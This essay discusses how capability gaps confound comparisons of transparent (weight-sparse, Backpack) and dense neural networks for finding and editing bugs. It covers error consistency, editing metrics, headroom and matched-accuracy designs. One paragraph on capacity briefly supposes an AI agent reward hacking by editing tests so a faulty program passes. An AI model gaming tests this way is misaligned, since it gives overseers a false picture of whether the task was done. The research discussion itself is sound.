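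If the official label of a photograph is "canoe" and the network outputs "paddle", the network may have identified another object in the picture, and there may be no bug for the inspector to find. An experiment that concentrates on errors made by only one of the two models would probably contain many such cases, and the model with more of them would be at a disadvantage.

Compression can change a language model's answers while its accuracy stays the same. Dutta and colleagues measured the side effects of quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) by the percentage of answers that flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In an example with two models that both have 80% accuracy, 20% of the answers flip. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* points out that this percentage isn't corrected for chance. Accurate models have less room to disagree, so a low percentage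 of flips between two strong models doesn't necessarily mean that their errors coincide.

### How much do dense networks differ from each other?

Even two dense networks of the same design make different errors if they start from different random weights. A difference in errors between a transparent and a dense model is informative only as far as it exceeds this variation.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) compared pruned networks with the original dense network and with a second dense network trained separately. They made the pruned networks by repeatedly removing some of the original's weights and retraining it. When they added random noise to test images, the pruned networks matched the original's predictions more often than the separately trained network did. They also hid all but the tenth of each image's pixels that mattered most to the original. The pruned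 networks could still classify these images confidently, but the separately trained network could not.

A sparse network can thus be closer to its dense parent than two dense networks are to each other. The similarity weakened as pruning removed more weights, and it broke down on the pixel test at 98%. It also depends on a common origin, which the pruned and unpruned networks in the ImageNet experiment did not have. A transparent model trained from scratch also has no common origin with the dense model, but one that reuses the dense model's features may inherit its bugs.

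Differences in architecture can add to the ordinary variation between training runs. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) trained convolutional networks and vision transformers to classify retinal scans. After every pass through the data, they recorded which training images each network classified correctly. Networks often learned an image and later got it wrong again, and Daga and Ramu estimated how quickly this happened for each image. The rank correlation of these estimates between runs was 0.45 for one type of network and 0.59 for the other. Between the two types it was only 0.30, although both were trained on the same images.

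Changing the architecture therefore made more difference than rerunning the same one. This seems to conflict with the high error consistency of the sixteen classifiers, but those were all convolutional networks, and the two experiments measured different things. Daga and Ramu followed training images during learning, whereas an inspector usually sees errors that a finished model makes on new inputs. Their figures do show why the within-type comparison is necessary. A correlation of 0.30 between a transparent and a dense model would look low by itself, but less so if two runs of the dense model reach only 0.45.

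### Capacity and the kind of bug

A network with fewer usable weights has less capacity, meaning that it can represent fewer patterns, and its bugs depend partly on which patterns it loses. Hooker and colleagues found that images with rare attributes were overrepresented among the changed images in the portrait data. They suggest that dense networks use much of their capacity for unusual examples. Daga and Ramu cite theoretical work by Feldman that is consistent with this. When data contain many rare types of example, a model has to memorise some of them to do well on new data. A sparse model may therefore handle common cases about as well as a dense one but systematically fail on rare ones.

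Sparsity also makes some existing weaknesses much worse. Removing 90% of the weights lowers the ImageNet networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.7% to 72.6%, a relative loss of about 5%. On brightened photographs, the relative loss is 8%. On photographs with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, accuracy falls from 42% to 25%, a relative loss of 40%. An experimenter who collected errors on noisy photographs would get many more from the sparse network than they would expect from the difference on ordinary ones, and a much larger share of those errors might have the same cause.

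Such a weakness can exist even when the two models have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Liebenwein and colleagues measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. For the small network ResNet20, the limit was 85% on ordinary pictures but averaged 67% on pictures with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. Removing three quarters of its weights would therefore keep the loss within half a point on ordinary pictures but not on the corrupted ones. The size of the effect varied widely between networks. For the wider WRN16-8, the limit fell only from 98% to 96%.

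Training data matters as well as capacity. When Liebenwein and colleagues added corrupted pictures to the training data, the pruned networks recovered much of their robustness, including to corruptions absent from training. They conclude that the pruned networks had enough capacity to handle the corruptions but needed training examples, whereas larger networks became more robust without them. Some of the bugs that distinguish a sparse model from a dense one may therefore result from the training data and disappear with better data. They caution that the new corruptions resembled the ones used in training, so the improvement might not extend to very different ones.

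A model with more capacity can still use a misleading cue, or shortcut, such as the backgrounds in the earlier pictures of birds and dogs. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training pictures have the usual backgrounds, sky for birds and bamboo forest for dogs, and the other 50 have them swapped. A small network that uses only the background gets 95% of the training pictures right, and its 50 errors make the shortcut obvious. A larger network might learn to recognise the animals and avoid this bug. But it might also use the background as a general rule and memorise the 50 exceptions. It would then classify every training picture correctly but still fail on a new picture of a bird in a forest.

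In that case both networks have the same bug, but it causes fewer training errors in the larger one. An inspector who starts from training errors would find the shortcut quickly in the small network and might miss it in the large one, whichever of the two was transparent. Size alone doesn't determine whether a network learns to recognise the animals or memorises the exceptions, so the experimenter has to test for the shortcut with new pictures in which the usual background is swapped.

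Other bugs can't exist below a certain level of capability. One example is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the way its work is scored instead of doing the task. An AI agent asked to repair a program might edit the tests so that the faulty program passes. To do this, it has to find the test files, work out what they check and change them without breaking anything else. A small transformer that can only continue short passages of Python can't do any of this. A search for reward hacking in a weight-sparse model of that kind would find nothing, but that wouldn't show that transparency prevents the bug or makes it easier to find.

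### A bug that sparse and dense models share

Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and dense models token by token and observed that largely the same tokens (words and word fragments) are hard for both. The two sets of losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points.

The correlation between two models' per-token losses can miss differences that matter for debugging. If a sparse model's loss were 20% higher on every token, the correlation would be perfect, but the sparse model would be less capable and might make more errors. Even models with different bugs would have correlated losses, because some tokens are hard for any model, such as the arbitrary name a programmer gives to a new variable, and others are easy for any model. A bug that affects only a few tokens in a million would barely change the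 correlation.

More specific evidence comes from the bug in closing nested Python lists, which Gao and colleagues found by reading a circuit. A flat list such as `[1, 2]` ends with one square bracket, while a nested list such as `[[1, 2]]` ends with two. To choose correctly, the model has to track how deeply the list is nested.

It does this in three steps. First, an opening bracket switches on a signal that works as a bracket detector. An attention head, a component that collects information from earlier tokens, then averages the detector's values over the whole preceding text, giving nearly equal weight to every token. The model treats a higher average as deeper nesting. Finally, a second attention head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, this head sends a signal to close two brackets. If it is below, the model closes one.

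The bug is in the second step, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector has the value 1 at an opening bracket and 0 at any other token, and that the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens with one opening bracket, the average is 1/20 = 0.05, and the model closes one bracket. With two, the average is 2/20 = 0.10, and the model correctly closes two. After 40 tokens, the average for two opening brackets has dropped to 2/40 = 0.05, the same as for the short flat list, so the model closes one bracket where it should close two. It starts to fail at the 29th token, when 2/*n* first drops below 0.07.

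Gao and colleagues call this failure context dilution. In the complete model, the error appeared as the nesting signal weakened. They also used the circuit to find the opposite failure. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the average rose and the model closed two brackets instead of one.

Dense models of similar capability fail in the same way, so the bug isn't specific to sparse weights. In this case, examining a transparent model's internals revealed a defect in dense models whose internals nobody had examined. The dense models may also average over the text, which would explain the failure, but the shared errors don't prove it. A dense model could lose track of brackets in a long list for some other reason, and might then need a different fix.

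The result also depends on the two models being similarly capable. Because weight-sparse models are so inefficient, a dense model trained with the same compute would be far more capable. It might have learned to count brackets in a way that doesn't depend on the length of the text. In that case, an experimenter would find context dilution only in the sparse model, but could not credit the discovery to transparency alone, because the dense model would not have the bug.

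## How does a capability gap change the editing tasks and their scores?

Once someone has found a bug such as context dilution, the next step is to repair it. Most research on editing language models deals with single facts, which are simpler than counting brackets. The experimenter picks a fact, changes the model so that it gives a new answer, and checks what else has changed. The score depends on the editing method and on what the model knew beforehand, so a capability gap between models can affect it.

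### What the three scores measure

Researchers have traditionally evaluated three properties of an edit, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Success (also called efficacy or reliability) means the edited model gives the new answer to the original question. Generalisation means it also gives the new answer to rewordings of that question. Locality means its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with the outdated answer that Ilya Sutskever is OpenAI's chief scientist. After a good edit, the model should name Jakub Pachocki, pick him in a multiple-choice version of the question, and still give its old answer to a question about OpenAI's chief executive.

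*Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) gives a standard formula for success. An edit succeeds if the model then finds the new answer more probable than the old one:

*P*(new) > *P*(old)

Making the new answer more probable than the old one is easier in a model that gave the old answer a low probability before the edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dense model gives the old answer a probability of 0.60 and the new one 0.001. An edit then has to raise the ratio of new to old more than 600-fold. If a weaker transparent model gives the old answer 0.02 and the new one 0.01, the ratio only has to more than double. An edit that raises the ratio tenfold in both models will succeed in the transparent one and fail in the dense one.

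An edit can also pass this test without teaching the model the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) checks for this with negated questions. If an edit has taught a model that somebody's native language is English, the model shouldn't complete "Her native language is not" with "English". The paper concludes that most of the measured gains are illusory and come from shortcuts. Negated questions would be useful in comparing transparent and dense models, but a weak model may misread negation even before the edit, and would then lose points for a weakness unrelated to editing.

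Capability is more likely to help with generalisation, because the model has to recognise that two differently worded questions mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues also test portability, a more demanding version in which the model has to get the consequences of an edit right. For example, if an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Sutskever to Pachocki, the chief scientist's birthplace should change from Russia to Poland. A model that doesn't know Pachocki's birthplace can't get this right, even if the edit itself is good.

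An editing method can have a high success rate and still fail to generalise to rewordings. GRACE stores corrections in a separate memory instead of changing the model's weights. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) applied it to the dense model GPT2-XL and reported 99.57% success on CounterFact, a standard collection of deliberately false facts. On rewordings, GRACE scored 3.77%, barely above the unedited model's 3.42%.

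Locality has the opposite problem, since an unedited model scores 100%. A simple average of the three scores, as used in that comparison, gives the unedited GPT2-XL 34.47% on CounterFact. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* instead uses the harmonic mean, which is zero whenever one of the scores is zero.

Locality can also look better in a weaker model because there is less correct behaviour for an edit to damage. Suppose a dense model answers 80 of 100 unrelated questions correctly and a transparent model answers 40. If an edit makes each model fail a tenth of the questions it previously got right, the dense model loses 8 correct answers and the transparent model loses 4. On a multiple-choice test, an edit can barely lower the score of a model that already performs at chance.

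Other ways of measuring locality have different biases. Huang and colleagues count the answers that stay the same after the edit, right or wrong. A weak model that gives the same answer to most questions could do very well on this measure, while one that gives several wrong answers nearly equal probability could do badly, because a tiny change would switch its answer. An experimenter could instead count only questions that each model answered correctly before the edit. The stronger model would then be tested on more of the difficult questions, where its knowledge may be more fragile.

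### Correcting an error and overwriting a fact

Some editing experiments correct something the model gets wrong. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, start from a "failure set" of inputs that a model got wrong and try to improve its performance on these and similar inputs. Other experiments overwrite something the model gets right, often with a false answer, to see whether the method can change it. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines editing as requiring that the model's memory already contains the original fact.

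A capability gap determines which errors exist for the correction task and which facts are available for the overwriting task. A fact that only the dense model has learned is a valid overwriting test case only for that model.

Many test collections mix the two tasks. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, a dense model, on three widely used collections before editing it, and it already answered 37%, 47% and 61% of the questions correctly. One form of fine-tuning then raised its accuracy to practically 100% on all three, a gain of 63, 53 and 39 points. The gains differ only because the starting points did. A model's remaining room for improvement is called its headroom. If a transparent model starts at 50% and a dense one at 70%, the transparent model can gain up to 50 points and the dense one only 30.

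To test correction by itself, Huang and colleagues started with 143,557 facts from Wikidata, removed the ambiguous ones, and collected each model's wrong answers. They found 12,619 for Llama2-7B, 13,210 for Llama3-8B and 14,366 for Mistral-v0.3-7B. They tested each model on about 2,000 of its own errors, so every model started with a success score of zero. The fine-tuning method that had reached nearly 100% on older datasets corrected only around 60% of the errors in Llama2-7B and Mistral.

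This gives the models equal room to improve but tests each on its own set of questions. The same method did better on Llama3-8B than on Mistral, which could mean that Llama3-8B is easier to edit or that its errors are easier to correct. Comparing a transparent model with a dense one would raise the same ambiguity.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A dense model knows 700 of 1,000 facts, a transparent model knows 500, and the two have 450 in common.

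| Invented figures | Dense model knows | Dense model doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent model knows | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Transparent model doesn't know | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The dense model's correction set has 300 facts and the transparent model's has 500, with 250 in both. The transparent model's other 250 are facts that the dense model learned unaided, which may make them easier to insert. Suppose editing works on 80% of the facts that one model learned unaided and on 40% of those that neither knows, and that transparency makes no difference. The dense model then has 0.8 × 50 + 0.4 × 250 = 140 successful corrections out of 300, or 47%. The transparent model has 0.8 × 250 + 0.4 × 250 = 300 out of 500, or 60%. Both models would score 40% if they were tested only on the 250 facts that neither knows, though that restriction has its own problems.

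With overwriting, the advantage could go to the dense model. Its set contains the 450 facts that both models learned and 250 that only the dense model learned. If these 250 are rarer facts that are stored less firmly, they may be easy to overwrite. Suppose overwriting works on 60% of the facts that both models learned and on 90% of those that only one model learned. The dense model would score 71% and the transparent model 63%, though transparency again has no effect.

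The assumption that facts one model learned unaided are easier to insert into the other has some indirect support. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examines by hand what happens to edits when a model is trained further. The edits that disappeared tended to involve rare terms, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. Some edits involving common words failed at first but began to work later. Facts that a dense model learns from its training data are probably more common on average than those it misses. But this evidence mostly concerns how long edits last, not how easy they are to make. If the transparent model saw the same data and still missed those 250 facts, it may lack the capacity for them, which would make them harder to insert.

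### Editing a Backpack

The most informative comparison so far involves the Backpack, a partly transparent language model that Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Backpack Language Models*. It has 16 "sense vectors" for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. People can read a sense vector by listing the words whose scores it raises most. One for "science", for instance, favours "fiction" and "fictional", and another favours "replication" and "citation". To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

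*o* = Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ₗ* *αⱼₗ* · *C*(*xⱼ*)*ₗ*

Here *C*(*xⱼ*)*ₗ* is sense vector *l* of the word in position *j*, and *αⱼₗ* is its weight, which depends on the context. The vector doesn't depend on the context, so editing it changes its contribution to the word scores in the same way everywhere, scaled by the weight. An ordinary dense transformer computes the weights, and it accounts for 124 million of the model's 170 million parameters.

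Hewitt and colleagues also trained a 124-million-parameter transformer on the same text. The Backpack's perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, was 20.1, nearly the same as the transformer's 20.2. The researchers then tried to reduce gender bias on prompts such as "My CEO said that", where the next word could be "he" or "she". To score bias, they divided the probability of the more likely pronoun by that of the other and averaged the result over many prompts, so an unbiased model scores 1.

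In the Backpack, sense vector 10 of many professions expressed the stereotype. Removing it lowered the bias from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best reduction for each profession lowered it to 2.16. In the transformer, removing the direction that separates "he" from "she" from each profession's word vector lowered the bias only from 7.02 to 6.72.

Headroom can't explain the Backpack's advantage here. The dense model had more bias to remove, yet its score fell by only 0.30, while the Backpack's fell by up to 2.18. As a share of the distance to 1, that is a reduction of 5% for the dense model and up to 65% for the Backpack. But the two models started with different amounts of bias despite their equal loss, and Hewitt and colleagues say they have no strong hypothesis for why. The dense model's editing method was also rather weak, since it changes only the word vectors at the input and leaves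 any bias in later layers. The experiment shows that the Backpack offers an easy way to reduce this bias, but a better method might have reduced the dense model's bias much more.

Hewitt and colleagues also edited facts in the Backpack, such as making it associate "MacBook" with HP instead of Apple, but they showed the results through sample texts rather than scores.

### Does the Backpack's advantage survive a capability correction?

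A later experiment, in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024), scored models on six tasks, which covered capitals, company bosses, recent events, stereotypes, gendered pronouns and difficult grammar. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues gave the models one simple statement per behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", then tested them on more natural text, such as a paragraph that leads up to the name of the capital. Each task had a threshold for success, such as a probability of at least 20% for the right capital or less than 0.1% for a stereotype.

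They also limited how much an edit could raise the model's loss on general text, to at most 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% above the original's. These shared limits make it possible to compare methods that would otherwise trade success against locality in different ways.

Sense fine-tuning, a method developed for the Backpack, automatically picks about 10 sense vectors per example and trains only those. It looks for vectors with a high weight in the example but a low weight in ordinary text. To teach the model that the capital of Nauru is Yaren, it changes vectors belonging to "aur", a fragment of "Nauru", so that they raise the scores of "Y" and "aren". At the strictest budget, sense fine-tuning raised the Backpack's average success rate by 4.8 points from 29.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights raised it by 0.3 points, and LoRA, which trains a small addition to selected weight matrices, raised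 it by 0.1.

All three methods started from the same Backpack, so there was no capability gap. The result is good evidence that readable parts help with editing a Backpack. It can't show that a Backpack is easier to edit than a dense model, because LoRA's poor result may be specific to Backpacks. At the middle budget, LoRA gained 0.6 points on the Backpack but 6.1 on GPT-J, a dense model with 6 billion parameters. Hewitt and colleagues didn't include the obvious dense counterpart, the 124-million-parameter transformer from 2023.

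They did compare the edited Backpack with GPT-J in an indirect way. They calculated how sense fine-tuning had changed the Backpack's log-probabilities for each word and added this change, scaled by a factor *β*, to GPT-J's own:

log *P*(combined) = log *P*(GPT-J) + *β* · [log *P*(edited Backpack) − log *P*(original Backpack)] + constant

GPT-J's weights do not change. The next table compares this combination with the Backpack alone and with the better of the two direct methods, full fine-tuning and LoRA. The figures are average gains in percentage points, with each gain as a share of the possible gain, calculated from the starting success rates, in brackets.

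| Allowed rise in loss | Backpack alone (starts at 29.6%) | GPT-J, direct editing (starts at 40.2%) | GPT-J with the Backpack's changes (starts at 40.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.6 (12%) | 11.5 (19%) | 8.3 (14%) |
| 0.01% | 6.0 (9%) | 6.1 (10%) | 5.6 (9%) |
| 0.001% | 4.8 (7%) | 1.0 (2%) | 4.1 (7%) |

At the strictest budget, the Backpack's advantage remains after correcting for headroom. The last two columns start from the same model, and the changes from the Backpack gain about four times as much as direct editing. At the two looser budgets, direct editing of GPT-J does slightly or clearly better. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a weaker model may still be easier to edit because of its architecture. The last row supports this only for users who can tolerate almost no damage elsewhere.

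Even that row is somewhat uncertain. Hewitt and colleagues report that results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate, and they tried 25 combinations of settings for each method on the Backpack but only 10 for direct editing of GPT-J. They also ran GPT-J with 16-bit numbers and the Backpack with 32-bit ones. The 16-bit format may round away the very small weight changes that a strict budget requires. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, since full fine-tuning also gained almost nothing on the Backpack.

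The advantage also depends on the task. Almost four fifths of the Backpack's total gain at the strictest budget comes from gendered pronouns and grammar. On capitals, sense fine-tuning gained 2.6 points and full fine-tuning gained 2.0, but random variation between runs could explain the difference. An editing method can gain far more on a dense model when it has better information. At the middle budget, MEMIT, a method for inserting facts, gained 2.7 points on capitals in a dense model with 6.9 billion parameters, but 21.0 when Hewitt and colleagues specified which words named the country. Sense fine-tuning gained 4.3 points on the Backpack at that budget without this information.

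On bias tasks, a weaker model may have less room to improve than a stronger one. Hewitt and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of dense models of different sizes. Before editing, the models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did very well on the two bias tasks, apparently because they had not learned the biases. The larger models did better on facts and grammar but worse on stereotypes. A capability gap can therefore make a transparent model look easier to edit on one task and harder on another.

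### Recent comparisons

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that edits a transparent and a dense language model side by side after making them equally capable. In *STEM* (2026), Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues come closest in their choice of models, because they trained transparent models alongside dense ones at two sizes, 350 million and 1 billion parameters. In each feed-forward layer of the transparent models, they replace one of the three weight matrices with a table that has a separate entry for every token. If someone swaps the entries for "Spain" with those for "Germany" while the text still says "Spain", the model names Berlin as the capital instead of Madrid. But they illustrate the editing with examples like this one, which can't show how often it works or whether a dense model would do worse.

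The capability gap can also favour the more transparent model. Sadhukhan and colleagues report that STEM improves accuracy by up to 3–4% over the dense baselines, and by about 9–10% on some tests that rely on knowledge. In a correction test, the dense model would then have more errors to correct and more room to improve.

Other work avoids the gap by editing only dense models. *SCAN* (2026) uses transcoders, which are readable approximations of a network's layers, to decide where to edit three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It compares the results with those of other editing methods on the same models. This tests whether interpretation helps with editing, but not whether a transparent architecture does. Madsen and colleagues describe how users of Steerling-8B can strengthen or suppress a named concept without retraining, which is a different operation from replacing a single fact.

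### Can better scoring remove the effect?

The simplest correction for headroom is to report the gain as a share of the possible gain:

share = (after − before) / (100 − before)

This works well if every remaining error is equally hard to correct. In the invented example with 1,000 facts, editing raised the dense model's accuracy from 70% to 84% and the transparent model's from 50% to 80%. The raw gains are 14 and 30 points, which are 47% and 60% of the possible gains. The correction reduces the transparent model's advantage but doesn't remove it, because the two sets of errors still differ in difficulty. If the test contains only errors, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, accuracy before editing is zero, so the share equals the raw gain. The share is also unstable when accuracy is already close to 100%. On a test with 100 questions, a model that goes from 98% to 99% achieves half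 its possible gain with one more correct answer.

A fixed damage budget addresses a different problem by limiting how much a method can harm the rest of the model to make an edit succeed. But a budget for average loss can miss damage concentrated on a few texts. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included "hard negatives", texts that an edit is especially likely to disrupt. After an edit about the capital of Japan, for example, the model should still be able to complete a sentence about the temples of Kyoto. At the loosest budget, sense fine-tuning raised the Backpack's loss on these texts by about 9% on average, even though its loss on general text rose by no more than 0.1%. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did almost no harm on the hard negatives. At the strictest budget, the extra damage from sense fine-tuning almost disappeared.

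The budget also depends on the model's starting loss. Hewitt and colleagues set it as a percentage of that loss because the same absolute increase matters more to a model with a low loss. A budget of 0.1% allows an increase of 0.0034 for a model with a loss of 3.4 and 0.0023 for one with a loss of 2.3, so the weaker model's loss may rise by almost 50% more in absolute terms. An absolute budget would allow both models the same increase but would be stricter for the weaker one relative to its starting loss. Whether the Backpack's changes or direct editing worked better on GPT-J also depended on the budget, so an experimenter should report the results at several budgets, along with the damage on hard negatives.

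## Does matching accuracy or loss make the comparison fair?

Better scoring can't make up for a difference between the errors themselves, so many researchers try to close the capability gap before the test by bringing the transparent and dense models to the same accuracy or loss. Whether this matched-accuracy design makes the comparison fair depends on which effect of transparency they want to estimate.

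### Two effects of transparency

Let *Y* be the debugging score, such as the percentage of errors that an inspector can explain. The total effect is the difference in average score between the transparent and the dense model that developers can build with the same budget:

total effect = E[*Y*(transparent)] − E[*Y*(dense)]

Here E is the average over repeated training runs and inspectors. The budget might be compute, money or training data, and the experimenter has to say which. The models' accuracy can differ, so the total effect includes any effect of the weaker model's extra errors on the score.

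The controlled direct effect compares the models at the same capability, *a*:

direct effect at *a* = E[*Y*(transparent, *a*)] − E[*Y*(dense, *a*)]

*Y*(dense, *a*) is the score a dense model would get if somebody set its accuracy to *a*.

The earlier invented example shows how far apart the two effects can be. The inspector explained 70% of the simple errors and 20% of the subtle ones in either model. Suppose now that transparency does help a little and raises her success with simple errors to 80%. Suppose also that 60% of the errors are simple in any model with 80% accuracy, and 20% in any model with 90% accuracy. The debugging scores are then:

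| Invented debugging scores | Accuracy 80% | Accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 50% | 30% |
| Transparent model | 56% | 32% |

If the budget allows either a dense model with 90% accuracy or a transparent one with 80%, the total effect is 56 − 30 = 26 points. At 80% accuracy, the direct effect is 6 points, so the other 20 come from the transparent model's lower accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the direct effect is 2 points.

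Someone choosing a model needs the total effect, while a researcher studying readability by itself needs the direct effect. The direct effect can change with capability. Weight-sparse transformers are small and weak, so a matched comparison involving them estimates the direct effect only at low capability. The effect could be larger or smaller in a model as strong as current chatbots.

### Different routes to the same accuracy

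Matching accuracy solves some problems. Two models with the same accuracy on a test make the same number of errors, so percentages of those errors have the same denominator. The models also have equal room to improve on that test, and people who see their outputs have less reason to distrust one more than the other.

An experimenter can reach a given accuracy in several ways, and each leads to a different comparison model. She can enlarge the transparent model or train it for longer, or she can weaken the dense model by shrinking it, stopping its training early or training it on less data.

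Improving the transparent model can change its readability. Widening a sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowers its loss and shrinks its circuits. Training on more text also lowers the loss, but Gao and colleagues report that it generally makes the circuits larger. Two experimenters could therefore bring the same sparse design to the same loss, one shrinking its circuits and the other enlarging them. A wider model also has more parts, which matters if the inspector has only an hour to find a bug.

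A shrunken dense model may fail on rare cases, much as heavily pruned networks do, which could make its bugs more like those of a sparse model. However, few people would use a dense model deliberately made too small, so the result may have little relevance to the dense models people want to debug.

A dense model that stops training early still has all its capacity, but it has not learned everything it could. Some of its defects would disappear with more training, so an inspector could spend her time explaining a mistake that the finished model doesn't make. An early snapshot can also differ from a finished model because of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In the models from *Sparse Transformer*, this rate falls from 0.0003 to 0.00001 during training. Halfway through, it is still about half its initial value, so the weights have had less chance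 to settle.

With less data, the outcome depends on which examples the experimenter leaves out. If she removes them at random, rare types of example may almost disappear while common ones remain plentiful. If she removes a whole topic, she may create a specific bug, as Idahl and colleagues did on purpose with film reviews.

Suppose that an experimenter tries three of these methods on the dense model in the invented example and brings it down to 80% accuracy each time. It always makes 200 errors, but the share of simple ones varies:

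| How she weakens the dense model | Simple errors | Subtle errors | Dense model's score | Transparent model's lead (score 56%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer neurons | 100 | 100 | 45% | 11 points |
| Shorter training | 140 | 60 | 55% | 1 point |
| Less data | 60 | 140 | 35% | 21 points |

In every row, the real benefit of transparency is that the inspector explains 80% of simple errors instead of 70%. Yet the transparent model's lead ranges from 1 to 21 points, because equal accuracy doesn't guarantee an equal mix of errors. An experimenter who uses only one method of matching accuracy can't tell how much of the lead comes from that method. The direct effect at accuracy *a* is well defined only if it makes no difference how a model reached *a*, or if the experimenter specifies the method.

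Models with the same loss can still differ in particular skills and defects, as the Backpack and its dense counterpart did in gender bias. The losses also never match exactly. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) compares transformers that have a readable layer inserted before each feed-forward layer with dense models trained to within 1% of their loss. At the rate that Madsen and colleagues found for their dense models, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about 18% more compute. In this comparison, the transparent models matched or beat the dense baseline on every performance measure, so any remaining capability gap would be in their favour.

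Comparing models at similar loss can still reveal differences in interpretability. In an early trial from the same project, placing the readable layer before the attention mechanism led to a similar loss but noticeably worse interpretability.

The two models also need equally good methods of inspection. A sparse autoencoder translates a dense network's internal signals into a longer list of features, few of them active at once. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on those features or directly on the dense signals. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which the advantage of the feature-based probes shrank once the researchers added a better way of combining the dense signals across a text. A debugging experiment could likewise exaggerate the transparent model's advantage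 if the person inspecting the dense model has a poor tool.

Researchers can also make a trained dense model sparse while holding its performance steady, as in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), although this partly reorganises its circuits.

### What matched comparisons have found

The best-known result at equal loss is the 16-fold difference in circuit size between a sparse and a dense model. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, the model must distinguish a variable that holds a set from one that holds a string, because adding to each takes a different command. For each task, they searched for the smallest group of nodes (neurons and similar units) that could still reach a target task loss when every other node was frozen at its average value. The target was usually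 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of roughly 86%.

Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. They took the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, which keeps one enormous circuit from dominating the result. If a dense circuit were 4 times as large as the sparse one on one task and 64 times as large on another, the overall ratio would be 16, the square root of 4 × 64. The advantage on individual tasks can therefore be much smaller or larger than 16-fold. When they varied the required task loss, the overall ratio stayed about the same.

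This design matches the models on pretraining loss and on how well each circuit performs its task. The difference is too large to blame on a small mismatch in capability, but some of it may come from how the edges were counted. Gao and colleagues removed whole nodes, so every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counted as part of the circuit. If ten nodes each read from ten others, a dense circuit has 100 edges between them even if only a dozen are needed, while a sparse circuit with the same nodes might have only that dozen. Gao and colleagues say it would be better to remove edges directly, and this might shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones.

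Circuit size doesn't measure how well someone can debug a model, and Gao and colleagues call it "only a proxy" for interpretability. They also interpreted three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day each. They chose circuits that looked simple and report no equivalent attempt on dense circuits, so nobody knows how long those would have taken or whether the researcher would have found the same bugs. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the small circuits don't match the model's true computations. An inspector who trusted such a circuit might find a bug that the whole model doesn't have or miss a real one.

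*Sparse Transformer* compares one sparse model with several dense ones, so it shows how much the choice of match matters. It measures how well a short description captures what a neuron does. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most. It then tried to sort 20 new passages, using only that description, into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. Half of the passages activated the neuron, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

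| Model | Description score | 95% interval | Sparse model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 | – |
| Dense, same loss | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.261 |
| Dense, same width | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.199 |
| Dense, smallest | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.301 |

The sparse model's advantage is 0.261 over a dense model with the same loss and 0.199, about a quarter less, over a dense model with the same width. The dense model of the same width has a lower loss than the sparse model, so the transparent design has an advantage even over a more capable dense model.

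The intervals for these two dense models overlap, but their scores may still differ. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference at 0.062, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.14. Matching on loss rather than width may therefore make no difference here or a fairly large one. The advantage of sparsity is much clearer, with an interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.33 at equal loss and 0.13 to 0.27 at equal width.

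These intervals probably reflect only which neurons were sampled. Since all the models share one random seed, each score comes from a single training run. With another seed, the dense model of equal loss might have scored 0.64 and the one of equal width 0.63. Seed variation alone would be less likely to produce a gap of 0.2, but researchers would need several runs of each model to find out.

The size of the advantage also depends on how it is calculated. *Sparse Transformer* reports a 43% improvement over the dense model of equal loss (0.866 versus 0.605). But guessing earns 0.5, so it makes sense to count only the score above that. The sparse model then scores 0.366 and the dense one 0.105, a ratio of about 3.5. For the dense model of equal width, the ratio is 2.2.

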